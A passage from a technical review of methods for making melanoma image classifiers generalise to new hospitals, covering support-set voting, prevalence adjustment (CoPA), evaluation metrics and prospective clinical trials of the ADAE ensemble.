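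To classify a new image, the program takes a support set, a batch of images with known diagnoses. The network converts the new image and all the support images into features, which are lists of numbers. The program then measures the distance *d* between the new image's features and those of each support image, and gives each support image a weight of exp(−*d*), so that close matches count for more. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to melanomas:

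score = Σ *y*ᵢ · exp(−*d*ᵢ) / Σ exp(−*d*ᵢ), summed over the support images *i*,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a benign lesion. Suppose the support set has two melanomas at distances 1 and 2 and two moles at distances 2 and 3. The weights are 0.37 and 0.14 for the melanomas, and 0.14 and 0.05 for the moles. The melanomas have 0.50 of a total of 0.69, so the score is 73%.

The head has no weights to learn, so training changes only the network that produces the features, giving images with the same diagnosis more similar features. What the network learns therefore depends on which images it has to compare, and the team chose those images to remove the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis.

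Dark image corners can produce this effect. Suppose an image from the cancer hospital has dark corners and shows a lesion that looks as much like a melanoma as like a mole. Based on the lesion alone, its distance from every support image is 1, but the network also responds to the corners, which raises the distance to 2 for support images without dark corners. If the support set has eight melanomas and eight moles from the pooled data, about seven of the melanomas have dark corners, because most melanomas come from the cancer hospital, but only about one of the moles does. The melanoma score is then 67%, although the lesion itself looks no more like a melanoma than a mole.

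If all 16 support images come from the cancer hospital, they all have dark corners, the distances are all 1 and the score is 50%. If all 16 come from the screening practice, none has dark corners, the distances are all 2 and the score is again 50%. The corners change all the distances equally, so using them doesn't help a network in training.

The support set must also have equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions. Otherwise the cancer hospital's set would be 90% melanoma, and almost any lesion compared with it would get a high score. Wang and colleagues used eight images of each class and found that the results changed little with more than about five.

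In training, the network has to classify each image correctly using support sets from different hospitals in turn. For example, it might compare an image from Sydney with New York's examples at one point and with Queensland's at another. The team also tried an "explicit" version that takes one support set from each of two hospitals and adds a penalty of λ times the squared difference between the two predictions. It scored almost the same as the plain "implicit" version, which has the advantage of not needing a λ.

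The network has no labelled examples from a new hospital, so it compares the new images with its training data. It can use all the training images, a few chosen at random, or three typical points for each class, which a clustering algorithm calculates from the features.

A hospital with no melanomas cannot supply a balanced support set, and drawing each set from a single hospital removes only the differences between hospitals. If surgeons at all three training hospitals put ink next to suspicious lesions, ink would still separate the melanomas from the moles within each support set, and the network could keep using it.

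### Scores on the Vienna images

The competing methods in this table all use the hospital labels in training, but in different ways. The spread is the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | How it deals with the hospitals | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training (ERM) | Ignores them | 58.2 ± 2.9 |
| Class-balanced standard training | Shows the network equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions from each hospital | 63.0 ± 2.5 |
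| IRM | Looks for features for which the same linear classifier is best at every hospital | 57.9 ± 1.0 |
| CORAL | Penalises differences between hospitals in the average and covariance of the features | 59.1 ± 2.2 |
| Fish | Favours training steps that reduce the error at several hospitals at once | 64.4 ± 1.7 |
| LISA | Adds blends of two images that share a diagnosis or a hospital, but not both | 64.8 ± 2.3 |
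| CLOvE | Trains the network to give accurate probabilities at every hospital | 66.2 ± 2.2 |
| Nadaraya-Watson, balanced support sets from all hospitals | Balances the classes only | 61.9 ± 3.5 |
| Nadaraya-Watson, one hospital at a time, all training images at test time | Balances the classes and hides the hospital | 69.6 ± 2.3 |
| Nadaraya-Watson, one hospital at a time, three typical points per class | Balances the classes and hides the hospital | 71.1 ± 1.7 |

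Balancing the classes, which requires no new method, raised the score of standard training by 4.8 points, more than a third of the gain from 58.2 to 71.1. The Nadaraya-Watson head with balanced support sets from all hospitals did about as well as balanced standard training, as expected, since both remove only the differences in melanoma rate. The remaining 8 points or so came with the single-hospital support sets.

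IRM and CORAL did no better than standard training. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment*, from an overlapping team, notes that few such methods consistently beat standard training on real data. It adds that IRM can fail with too few training sites, and there were only three here.

The new method's 4.9-point lead over CLOvE is about four times its standard error, so luck in the five runs is unlikely to explain it. Two other things may have helped the new method. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of using the support images and reported the Vienna score of each, so 71.1 is the best of several attempts. With a few support images drawn at random, the same networks scored 57.5, no better than standard training. Wang and colleagues also had to write their own version of CLOvE because its code was not public, and researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their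 own.

A further experiment raises doubts about why the method works. The team froze the trained network and fitted an ordinary linear classifier to its features. The F1 fell to 61.4, or 63.4 for the explicit version, about the same as with class-balanced standard training. If the network had learned features that carried no information about the hospital, an ordinary classifier should have done well with them too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features work better with a vote than with a linear classifier. Alternatively, the features may still have carried some information about the hospital, and the linear classifier, trained on the unbalanced data, may have started using it again.

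If the features contain hospital information, an image's nearest neighbours should tend to come from the same hospital. For the tissue images, the team counted the hospitals that each image's 20 closest training images came from, and found a more even mix with single-hospital support sets. The same count for the skin images would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

### What the F1 score hides

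F1 counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, and the score from uninformative guessing depends on how common melanoma is in the test set. A program that flagged all 7,818 test images would catch all 1,113 melanomas, but only 14% of its flags would be correct, which gives an F1 of 25. Standard training scored 58.2, which is 33 points higher.

Very different classifiers can have an F1 of 58 on these images. The last column shows what each would score at a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, with the same sensitivity and specificity:

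| Sensitivity | Share of alarms that are correct | Melanomas missed, of 1,113 | Benign lesions flagged, of 6,705 | F1 | F1 at 2% melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42% | 56 | 1,460 | 58 | 15 |
| 70% | 50% | 334 | 779 | 58 | 19 |
| 50% | 70% | 557 | 239 | 58 | 31 |

Most doctors would probably prefer the first classifier for screening, because it misses a tenth as many melanomas as the third. But their F1 scores are indistinguishable in Vienna, and at 2% the third scores higher.

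If a classifier misses as many melanomas as it raises false alarms, its F1 equals its sensitivity. Under that assumption, the new method's increase in F1 from 58.2 to 71.1 would reduce missed melanomas from about 465 to 322, and false alarms by the same amount. That would be a large improvement. But Wang and colleagues do not report sensitivity and specificity, so the actual gain could be mostly in one or the other.

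They also give no AUC, which would have shown whether a method ranks lesions better or only has a better threshold. F1 is calculated at one threshold, so a network that ranks lesions well but gives nearly all of them low scores will raise few alarms and have a poor F1. Lowering its threshold would raise its F1. Some of the differences in the table of methods could come from thresholds rather than ranking.

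Wang and colleagues knew that F1 is unsuitable for comparing test sets with different melanoma rates. To see how the rate affected their method, they removed benign images from the Vienna set in steps and measured plain accuracy. The version with balanced support sets was more accurate when melanomas were common. The version without balancing was more accurate at the original rate of 14%, because it called more lesions benign and most lesions were benign. But the experiment only tested higher rates than that, and most clinics that might use such a program have rates well below 14%.

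According to *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (2019), the 2018 ISIC challenge had already switched to balanced accuracy to avoid measures that depend on the melanoma rate, and had added test images from institutions that supplied no training images.

### Two diagnoses and two countries in the "Vienna" test

Wang and colleagues report that 6,705 of the 7,818 test images are benign, the same as the number of nevi in HAM10000. The test set therefore consists of that collection's nevi and melanomas, without its other 2,197 images.

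About half of the missing images are benign keratoses, which doctors in Vienna also see, and leaving them out makes the task easier. This class includes lichen planus-like keratoses, which Tschandl and colleagues call especially challenging because they can have features that mimic melanoma, so doctors often cut them out. If the second classifier in the table above flagged 20% of the 1,099 benign keratoses, it would produce 220 more false alarms and its F1 would fall from 58 to 54.

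The test set also mixes two clinics, since about 15% of its images come from the Queensland practice. More than half of its benign images are MoleMax moles, which the 2019 algorithms classified far more accurately than the Queensland moles. A single F1 for "Vienna" combines these different groups.

### Which hospitals were in training

The article does not name the three training hospitals. It lists six institutions as the sources of its images, in Barcelona, Vienna, Queensland, New York, Sydney and Pittsburgh. Pittsburgh is surprising because *Robust Learning* describes a dataset of about the same size from the same archive, but lists Boston University and no hospital in Pittsburgh. The Massachusetts images that correspond to Boston include no melanomas, so they could not have supplied a balanced support set.

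If each institution had only one role, New York, Queensland and Sydney are the most likely training hospitals. The ten-source table lists 26,441 images from them, of which about 1,280 (5%) are melanomas. This low rate would help explain why balancing the classes improved the score so much. At a 5% melanoma rate, a lesion whose appearance is ten times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions has a 34% probability of being melanoma, so a standard network would not flag it. At Vienna's rate of 14%, the probability is 62%, and the network should flag the lesion.

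Queensland would be a poor source of examples because it has only about eight melanomas among 8,449 images, and each support set needs eight. The network would have seen the same few melanomas in every support set drawn from Queensland and could have memorised them.

The names "Barcelona1" and "Vienna1" raise a more serious question, because the ten-source table also has a Barcelona 2 and a Vienna 2, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether these groups were in the training data. Vienna 2 consists of MoleMax images from the same department, and fewer than 1% of them are melanomas. A network trained on it could have learned to call every MoleMax image benign, and would then have classified more than half of the test set's nevi correctly from the camera alone. This shortcut alone would raise the second classifier in the F1 table from 58 to about 69, almost as large a gain as the new method's.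 The modest score of standard training is weak evidence that it had no such help.

### The score that is missing

The score of 58.2 in Vienna does not show how much accuracy the network lost by changing hospital, because Wang and colleagues do not report its score on new skin images from the three training hospitals. They report both figures for the tissue images, where standard training had an accuracy of 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new one. The best version of their method lost 13 points instead of 23.

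The loss may not be similar on skin images, where the network might have done badly at the training hospitals too. Measuring it requires comparing AUC, or sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, rather than F1, because the hospitals have different melanoma rates. Even with these measures, a gap could arise because the lesions at one hospital are harder to classify. The surest check would be to train the same network again with some of the Vienna images included, then test both versions on the remaining Vienna images.

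There is also only one test hospital. The spread over five runs measures how much the result depends on the random start of training, so a small spread doesn't rule out that Vienna is unusually easy or difficult. Hospitals can differ a lot. In *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the same algorithm had an AUC of 0.775 at one hospital and 0.921 at the others combined. Wang and colleagues could have tested on each hospital in turn to see whether their method's lead holds elsewhere, though some of those tests would have been small because there are so few melanomas outside Barcelona and Vienna.

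### Fed-ISIC2019 and later splits

Fed-ISIC2019, the version of the 2019 challenge images in *FLamby*, divides the images among six simulated hospitals. It is meant for training one network across hospitals that keep their own images. Each hospital has both training and test images, for example 9,930 and 2,483 for Barcelona. The standard test is therefore in-distribution, because the network is tested on the same six hospitals it trained on.

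But its division of HAM10000 into the Queensland practice and three Vienna cameras is more useful than the single group in the Vienna test. Researchers could leave out all four groups, train on the rest, and report a score for each instead of one average. The groups vary widely in size, from 439 to 12,413 images.

| Data | Training | Choosing the model | Test | Is the test hospital new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
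| Camelyon17 | Three hospitals | A fourth | A fifth | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Three hospitals, not named | Barcelona 1 | Nevi and melanomas of HAM10000 | Probably |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | Part of each of six groups | Left to the user | The rest of each group | No |
| *Robust Learning* | Seven of the ten sources | New York 2 | New York 3 and Sydney | Sydney only |

Validating on Barcelona and testing on Vienna does not seem to have become a standard benchmark for skin images. Work in 2026 on unfamiliar hospitals still relies mostly on Camelyon17. *HypCBC* (2026) uses Camelyon17 with the usual five hospitals, but it divides its skin images by skin tone, which doesn't test transfer between hospitals. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) also tests on held-out Camelyon17 hospitals. It reports both accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities,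 and a doctor acting on a melanoma score would want to know both.

The experiment in the last row of the table is one of the two most similar to the Vienna test. The other is in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which repeated that row's setup. Both treat a batch of images from one place and period as a site. New York 1 is used for training, New York 2 for choosing the model and New York 3 for testing, so Sydney is the only new hospital in the test. Some of the rival methods also received unlabelled images from the test sites during training. A clinic could supply such images in practice, but it means that those sites were not entirely unseen. The two papers have a different aim from the Nadaraya-Watson experiment, as their methods let the network use clues that vary between sites and correct its predictions for the melanoma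 rate at each one.

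## Adjusting predictions to each clinic's melanoma rate

The Nadaraya-Watson experiment tried to stop a network's predictions from depending on the hospital. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* takes the opposite approach. Its method, CoPA, gives the network each clinic's melanoma rate for a given patient age, sex and lesion location, so the network only has to learn what the image adds to that rate. At a new clinic, a user enters the local rates without changing the network.

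### Splitting the prediction in two

With *x* for the image, *y* for the diagnosis, *z* for the patient's age, sex and body location, and *e* for the clinic, Bayes' rule is

*P*(*y* | *x*, *z*, *e*) = *P*(*x* | *y*, *z*, *e*) · *P*(*y* | *z*, *e*) / *P*(*x* | *z*, *e*).

CoPA assumes that *P*(*x* | *y*, *z*, *e*), which describes how a melanoma or a benign lesion looks in a given kind of patient, is the same in every clinic. The *e* then drops out of that factor. The denominator is the same for both diagnoses, so it only makes the two probabilities add up to 1. This leaves

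*P*(*y* | *x*, *z*, *e*) = Norm[ *f*(*x*, *z*) · *P*(*y* | *z*, *e*) ],

where *f* is a pair of numbers for how strongly the image points to each diagnosis, and Norm divides the two products by their sum. Only *P*(*y* | *z*, *e*), the local rate, changes from clinic to clinic.

Suppose a network gives a lesion a 50% chance of being melanoma at a clinic where 14.2% of such lesions are melanomas. Dividing by the rates gives 0.50 / 0.142 = 3.52 for melanoma and 0.50 / 0.858 = 0.583 for benign. At a clinic where the rate is 2.4%, the products are 3.52 × 0.024 = 0.085 and 0.583 × 0.976 = 0.569. They add up to 0.653, and 0.085 is 13% of that. The same image would get these scores at the rates of six of the archive's ten sources:

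| Source | Melanoma rate | Score for the same image |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona 1 | 40.4% | 80% |
| New York 3 | 20.8% | 61% |
| Vienna 1 | 14.2% | 50% |
| Sydney | 7.1% | 32% |
| Barcelona 2 | 2.4% | 13% |
| Queensland | 0.1% | 0.6% |

These scores use one melanoma rate for the whole clinic, which raises or lowers all of its scores together and leaves the AUC within the clinic unchanged. Using separate rates by age, sex and body location can also change the order in which the scores rank lesions. If the 2.4% clinic had a rate of 0.4% in patients under 40 and 6% in those over 60, the same evidence from the image would mean a 2% chance of melanoma in a young patient and 28% in an old one.

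CoPA also removes the reason to learn a shortcut such as the dark corners in the earlier example. There the same lesion pattern meant a 96% chance of melanoma at one clinic and 25% at another, and a standard network needed the corners to tell the clinics apart. A network that receives each clinic's melanoma rate can produce both probabilities by learning only that the pattern is three times as common in melanomas as in moles. At the third clinic, where the rate is 5%, the same ratio gives the correct 14%.

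### Training the network

The team trained CoPA on the archive in three steps:

1. For each source, they trained a small network to predict melanoma from age, sex and body location alone. They split the source's images in half and used the network trained on one half to supply the rates for the other, so that no lesion's own diagnosis went into its rate.
2. A pretrained ResNet-50 turned each image into features. A further layer combined these with the patient's age, sex and body location and produced *f*.
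3. The program multiplied *f* by the source's rates, compared the result with the reference diagnosis and adjusted the image network, leaving the rates fixed. It repeated this for 20,000 batches of images, moving from source to source.

The published steps leave out the normalisation. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct diagnosis, and −log(rate × *f*) = −log(rate) − log(*f*). Without normalisation, the rate only adds a constant to the error, so the network learns exactly what it would have learned without the rate. Common software normalises automatically, so the original experiments may have included some form of this step. Nguyen and colleagues write out the normalisation in their 2024 follow-up.

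The 9,251 Massachusetts images contain no melanomas, so the supplied rate is close to zero and the prediction is "benign" whatever the image shows. Learning that a coloured patch means a harmless mole therefore barely improves the network's predictions on these images, but the network also learns almost nothing else from them.

### The tests in New York and Sydney

The team trained on seven of the ten sources, which together have 55,374 images and about 4,400 melanomas. About 90% of these melanomas come from Barcelona 1 and Vienna 1. The team used New York 2 to choose the model, then tested it on New York 3 (20.8% melanoma) and Sydney (7.1%).

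The study compared CoPA with standard training and five other methods: IRM, CORAL, DANN, IWDANN and DRO. IRM and CORAL were also in the Vienna test. DANN uses a second branch to hide the source, as Fogelberg's group did, and IWDANN adds weights to allow for different melanoma rates. DRO is the worst-group training that Bissoto's team used against artefacts, here with groups defined by age, sex and body location.

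CoPA had the highest average F1 over five runs at both test sources. The paper shows the scores only in a bar chart, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the lead. For comparison, flagging every lesion would give an F1 of 13 out of 100 in Sydney and 34 on New York 3.

Sydney was probably the only hospital not in the training data, since New York 1 was included. The Sydney set has only about 134 melanomas.

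Part of CoPA's lead may come from knowing how common melanoma was at the test sources, since the other methods received at most unlabelled images from them. In principle, CoPA needs only a list of local patients with their diagnoses, without any images. The archive has no such separate lists, so the team took the rates from the diagnoses of the test lesions, again using one half of the lesions to set the rates for the other half.

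A useful comparison would be to train a network in the standard way and adjust its scores to the same rates afterwards. If this network performed as well, the special training would be unnecessary. The code, published as *CoPA* (2024), includes instructions for the ISIC experiment, so other researchers could run this comparison.

### Less accurate rates

A clinic might have only a rough idea of its rates. The team tested this situation mainly on artificial data. The network had to tell the digits 5 to 9 from the digits 0 to 4, and colour was linked to the answer. According to the formula that generated the data, the digits 5 to 9 made up 48% and 41% of the two training sets but only about 3% of the test set.

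CoPA's F1 generally rose as the team used more examples, from 10 up to 100,000, to estimate the rates. Results were generally poor when the team assumed that both classes were equally common. On the Sydney images, the clinic's overall melanoma rate was an acceptable substitute for separate rates by age, sex and body location. The separate rates were probably imprecise there, because each half of the Sydney set has only about 67 melanomas across all combinations of these three factors.

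The method also needs the patient details. The eight body locations listed for the archive cover only 79% of the images, so about a fifth presumably have no recorded location. When the team withheld the details at test time and averaged over ten random values instead, CoPA only occasionally beat standard training.

The 2024 version deals with both problems. During training, it randomly replaces the patient details with a placeholder, so the network learns to work without them. It also uses expectation maximisation (EM) to estimate a new clinic's rates from unlabelled images. It starts with a guess, scores every image, takes the average score as the new rate and repeats. On the same ISIC sources, this version matched or beat the other methods. In the experiments on real images, it generally beat the original CoPA, even though the original estimated its rates from the test sources' diagnoses.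 Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the new estimates overfit less. They leave open how many unlabelled images a clinic would need.

### A different camera or a different mix of lesions

When only the rate changes, adjusting for it works well. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues trained networks on 30 medical image tasks, none of them dermoscopic, and then changed the mix of diagnoses in the test data (*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, 2023). Adjusting each network using only the new rates reduced the average penalty for its errors by 25%. Of 53 recent papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration. Godau and colleagues also recommend setting the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a clinic should flag every lesion with a score above 1/51, or about 2%.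 The lesion in the table above would then be flagged everywhere except Queensland.

Godau and colleagues created these shifts by resampling one dataset, so the images stayed the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the disease rate at a given age and sex to differ between sets of intensive care records, and it also relies on shifts that the researchers introduced.

Moving a classifier to a real new clinic can also change the images. If a camera darkens the corners of every picture, the adjustment can still be correct, because dark corners are equally likely with either diagnosis and cancel out in the normalisation. But a network that has never seen dark corners may still misread the picture. A camera that hides fine pigment structures, or makes harmless moles look darker, changes *f* itself. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this conditional shift.

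The error can be large if the clinic also estimates its melanoma rate from the images. Suppose that in the training images, 80% of melanomas and 10% of benign lesions look suspicious. The new clinic's melanoma rate is 2.4%, but its camera makes 20% of benign lesions look suspicious. As a result, 21% of all its lesions look suspicious, and after enough rounds of EM the program estimates that 16% are melanomas. It then gives each suspicious lesion a 61% chance of melanoma, although the true chance is 9%. With the correct rate of 2.4%, it would give 16%, still too high but much closer. A clinic that can count its melanomas should therefore use that count instead of estimating the rate from the images.

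*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) found this kind of failure in networks that look for dividing cells on tissue slides. It compared EM with the opposite correction, described in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, which aligns the scores from a new scanner with those from the old one and assumes that the rate has not changed. For one small network on a scanner absent from its training data, the F1 scores were:

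| Dividing cells in the test | No correction | Rate adjusted by EM | Scores aligned with the old scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 0.725 | 0.552 | 0.760 |
| 20% | 0.609 | 0.411 | 0.566 |
| 60% | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.771 |

The new scanner changed how many cells the network flagged, and EM adjusted for this as if the rate had changed, which amplified the error. Aligning the scores helped at the natural rate but made predictions worse when the researchers changed the rate to 20% or 60%. Neither correction is safe for a clinic that does not know which kind of change it faces.

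CoPA's assumption fails in the archive even when the camera stays the same, because "benign" covers different lesions at different sources. For example, it can mean moles under routine monitoring at one source and moles that doctors removed because they looked suspicious at another. Age, sex and body location do not account for these differences.

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*) tested a program that ranks 419 skin conditions from ordinary photographs on cases from 22 Californian clinics absent from its training data. They recalibrated its scores on a fifth of the new cases to correct for the different mix of diagnoses. This raised the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the program's top three from 72.6% to 76.8% on photographs taken by clinicians, and from 69.7% to 77.8% on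 those taken by patients. Adding local examples of conditions that were rare in the original training data, then retraining and recalibrating, raised the shares to 85.3% and 83.1%. Recalibration alone therefore achieved a third of the full gain on the clinicians' photographs and about 60% on the patients'.

### Whether a classifier should use the clinic

The argument for using the clinic's melanoma rate is that doctors do so too. A dermatologist at a referral centre has good reason to be more suspicious of an ambiguous mole than a doctor screening the general public. Ignoring such information can also make predictions worse. In the experiment with coloured digits, CoPA beat a network that was given only grey images and so could not be misled by colour. That network had learned that high digits were common and could not correct for their rarity in the test. Age is an even clearer example of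 useful information, because melanoma is more common in older people.

Some methods make the classifier ignore the clinic because networks can learn to recognize it without being trained to. *When More is Less* (2023) found that networks trained only to detect disease on chest X-rays still stored which hospital an image came from, and could distinguish hospitals that were not in their training data. Patches as small as 8 by 8 pixels contained this information. A CoPA network still receives the whole image. Giving it each clinic's melanoma rate removes one reason to use the source, but it can still learn to interpret the same suspicious appearance differently for each source, for instance because the sources follow different rules for doubtful diagnoses. Methods that ignore the clinic also don't need local melanoma rates, which a small practice may not have and which can go out of date.

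*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews how machine learning papers decide that a correlation is "spurious" and identifies four standards: whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm. These standards can help explain why researchers disagree about adjusting predictions to each clinic's melanoma rate. A person would use a rate taken from a clinic's records, and that rate holds on new data as long as someone updates it. The same rate inferred from dark corners in the images fails both standards. Even a correct rate can do harm, because it lowers the scores of the few young patients who do have melanoma. That is a reason to set a low threshold, and perhaps to show doctors the evidence from the image separately from the rate.

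A rate can also be valid at one stage of care and misleading at another. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, make this point about hospital records, where a test order may show that a doctor is already worried. They cite an early version of a commercial sepsis model whose AUC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47 when predictions made after doctors had begun to plan treatment were excluded. An updated version lost only about 0.02 under a similar restriction, so the problem varies from model to model. The melanoma rate at a referral hospital is high partly because other doctors have already chosen which patients to send there, so it is valid for the hospital but misleading for a family doctor deciding whom to refer.

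The same mistake is easy to make within one clinic. In the 2020 challenge's training set, 29% of biopsied lesions were melanomas, compared with 1.8% of all photographed lesions. A clinic that took its rate from pathology reports and applied it to every lesion it photographed would adjust the 50% score from the example above to 71%, when the correct figure is about 10%.

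## The 2020 challenge winner in prospective clinical studies

Researchers tested CoPA and most of the other methods described so far on images that clinics had already collected. In a prospective study, researchers plan the test first and then collect images from new patients. Two prospective studies, in New York and Germany, tested ADAE ("All Data Are Ext"), the open-source program that won the 2020 ISIC challenge. Both studies cite the winners' description of ADAE and use the same 18 networks. A third trial, in Sydney and Vienna, tested the winner of the 2018 challenge.

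### How ADAE was built

ADAE is an ensemble, a group of networks whose scores are combined. *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020) describes its 18 networks, which differ in design and in the size of the images they receive. The team trained each one five times, holding out a different fifth of the data each time, so ADAE contains 90 trained networks.

Ha and colleagues trained on the 2020 challenge set merged with the 2019 set, which includes the 2018 images. The combined set has 58,457 images, 5,106 of them melanomas. They added the older images, 17.85% of which showed melanoma, because only 1.76% of the 2020 images did, too few for a stable AUC.

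The winning team compared its designs mainly by AUC on the merged images, a steadier measure than AUC on the 2020 images alone. Its ensemble, ADAE, scored 0.985 on the merged images, 0.960 on the 2020 images and 0.949 on the challenge's final test. A program that recognised only the source of each image would also score higher on the merged images (0.80) than on the 2020 images (0.72), so relying on the source could raise the merged AUC. These scores do not show how much ADAE relies on the source, because the lesions in the two sets also differ.

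Four of the 18 networks also receive the patient's age, sex and lesion location, the size of the image file and the number of images of that patient. File size and image count depend on how a clinic takes and stores photographs, so they could help a network recognise the source clinic. Their influence is probably small, since Ha and colleagues found that the image-only networks did better overall.

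The winning entry averaged the ranks of each image's 18 scores. Ranking works in a competition, where thousands of test images arrive together, but a single patient's image can't be ranked on its own. For clinical use, researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering averaged the logarithms of the 90 scores instead, which left the AUC on the challenge images almost unchanged.

### PROVE-AI in New York

Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) report the New York study, known as PROVE-AI, in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*. Between September 2021 and June 2022 they enrolled 435 adults at Sloan Kettering clinics in New York and New Jersey. All had agreed to a biopsy because a dermatologist wanted to rule out melanoma. Of their 603 lesions, 95 (16%) were melanomas, about half of them in situ. Nearly all the patients (96%) were White.

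The team fixed the threshold in advance, at the score where the classifier had caught 95% of the melanomas in the 2020 challenge's test set. In the new patients, the classifier caught 92 of 95 melanomas, or 96.8%, with a confidence interval from 91.1% to 98.9%. It left 190 of the 508 other lesions unflagged, a specificity of 37.4%.

Some eligible patients did not take part, and dermatologists might have enrolled mainly the lesions that worried them most. The team therefore also ran ADAE on 408 lesions that the main dermatologists had biopsied in the same months but had not enrolled. An earlier check had used 147 consecutive biopsies from 2020.

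| Images | Melanomas | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 challenge test, all lesions | – | 0.949 | 95% (set by the team) | – |
| 2020 challenge test, lesions with pathology only | – | 0.854 | – | – |
| Sloan Kettering biopsies from 2020 | 46 of 147 | – | 93% | 25% |
| PROVE-AI | 95 of 603 | 0.857 | 97% | 37% |
| Biopsies not enrolled in PROVE-AI | 25 of 408 | 0.862 | 100% | 35% |

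The winner's AUC was 0.949 in the challenge and 0.857 in the clinic, but it was already 0.854 on the challenge lesions that had a pathology report. Almost the whole drop therefore comes from leaving out the lesions that nobody biopsied, and no change of patients or date is needed to explain it.

ADAE's AUC of 0.949 is little evidence of how well it distinguishes melanomas from biopsied benign lesions, because few of the benign lesions in the challenge data were biopsied. If biopsied lesions make up 4% of the benign lesions in the test set, as they do in the training set, ADAE's AUC for melanomas against the unbiopsied lesions alone is about 0.95. At an AUC of 0.949, it scores a benign lesion above a melanoma in about one pair in 20, and at 0.857 in about one pair in seven.

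PROVE-AI tested the algorithm on new images, but they came from Sloan Kettering, which had supplied about a third of the 2020 training images and some of the test images the team used to set the threshold. Some patients may be in both the training data and the study, since the hospital had picked its training images from patients with a melanoma between 2015 and 2019, and 48% of the PROVE-AI participants had had one before.

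The study kept lesions with borderline pathology reports. Two dermatologists read each of these reports without seeing ADAE's score and classified the lesion as melanoma or not, and a third settled disagreements. The non-melanomas included 28 "atypical melanocytic proliferations", a diagnosis that Ha and colleagues had put under "unknown" in training. ADAE flagged 89% of them. These flags count as false alarms, although many doctors would want such a lesion removed.

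### Specificity from one dermatologist to the next

Eleven dermatologists enrolled patients, and one of them contributed 389 of the 603 lesions. The same program with the same threshold gave them very different numbers of false alarms:

| Dermatologist | Lesions | Melanomas | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 389 | 23 (6%) | 100% | 45% | 0.822 |
| 2 | 91 | 26 (29%) | 89% | 23% | 0.783 |
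| 3 | 56 | 29 (52%) | 100% | 0% | 0.756 |
| 4 | 28 | 0 | – | 21% | – |
| 5 | 22 | 11 (50%) | 100% | 9% | 0.926 |
| 6 to 11 | 17 | 6 (35%) | 100% | 27% | 0.924 |

ADAE flagged every lesion that dermatologist 3 enrolled, so its flags could not help that doctor distinguish melanomas from other lesions. Its AUC on the same lesions was 0.756, so its scores still partly separated the two groups, even though they all reached the threshold for flagging.

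Differences in photography are an unlikely cause, because trained technologists took the pictures at all the sites, but the lesions differed. Specificity was 50% for lesions up to 6 mm across and 17% for larger ones, 46% in patients under 65 and 24% in older patients, and 60% on skin without sun damage and 33% on sun-damaged skin. ADAE flagged 45% of the moles, 74% of the seborrheic keratoses, 87% of the lentigines (flat brown spots) and all the basal and squamous cell carcinomas. The flagged carcinomas count as false alarms here, although they need treatment.

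The specificity of 37% is therefore an average over one hospital's mix of lesions, most of which one doctor enrolled. Sensitivity varied much less between dermatologists, but most of them enrolled too few melanomas to measure it well.

### Eight hospitals in Germany

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) tested ADAE at eight German university hospitals, none of which had supplied images to the challenge sets used to train it. Between April 2021 and March 2023, the hospitals photographed and then removed 1,910 lesions from 1,716 adults. Doctors had suspected melanoma in every case, and pathologists confirmed it in 750 (39%).

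Doctors took six pictures of each lesion from different angles, and the program combined the six scores. The doctors had instructions to avoid known artefacts such as skin markings, so the study does not test how ink affects ADAE.

The team replaced the PROVE-AI threshold with one set on the 339 lesions from hospital 8, aiming for a sensitivity of at least 85%, and tested it on the 1,571 lesions from the other seven hospitals. At the new threshold, the model flagged 602 of 653 melanomas (92.2%) and left 618 of 918 other lesions (67.3%) unflagged. The AUC was 0.916, or 0.898 with a single image per lesion.

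| Hospital | Camera set-up | Lesions | Melanomas | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 567 | 245 (43%) | 91% | 63% | 0.901 |
| 2 | 1 | 265 | 55 (21%) | 89% | 73% | 0.922 |
| 3 | 1 | 66 | 39 (59%) | 90% | 33% | 0.775 |
| 4 | 2 | 215 | 123 (57%) | 96% | 70% | 0.937 |
| 5 | 2 | 106 | 31 (29%) | 90% | 80% | 0.932 |
| 6 | 3 | 176 | 67 (38%) | 88% | 66% | 0.890 |
| 7 | 3 | 176 | 93 (53%) | 96% | 69% | 0.934 |

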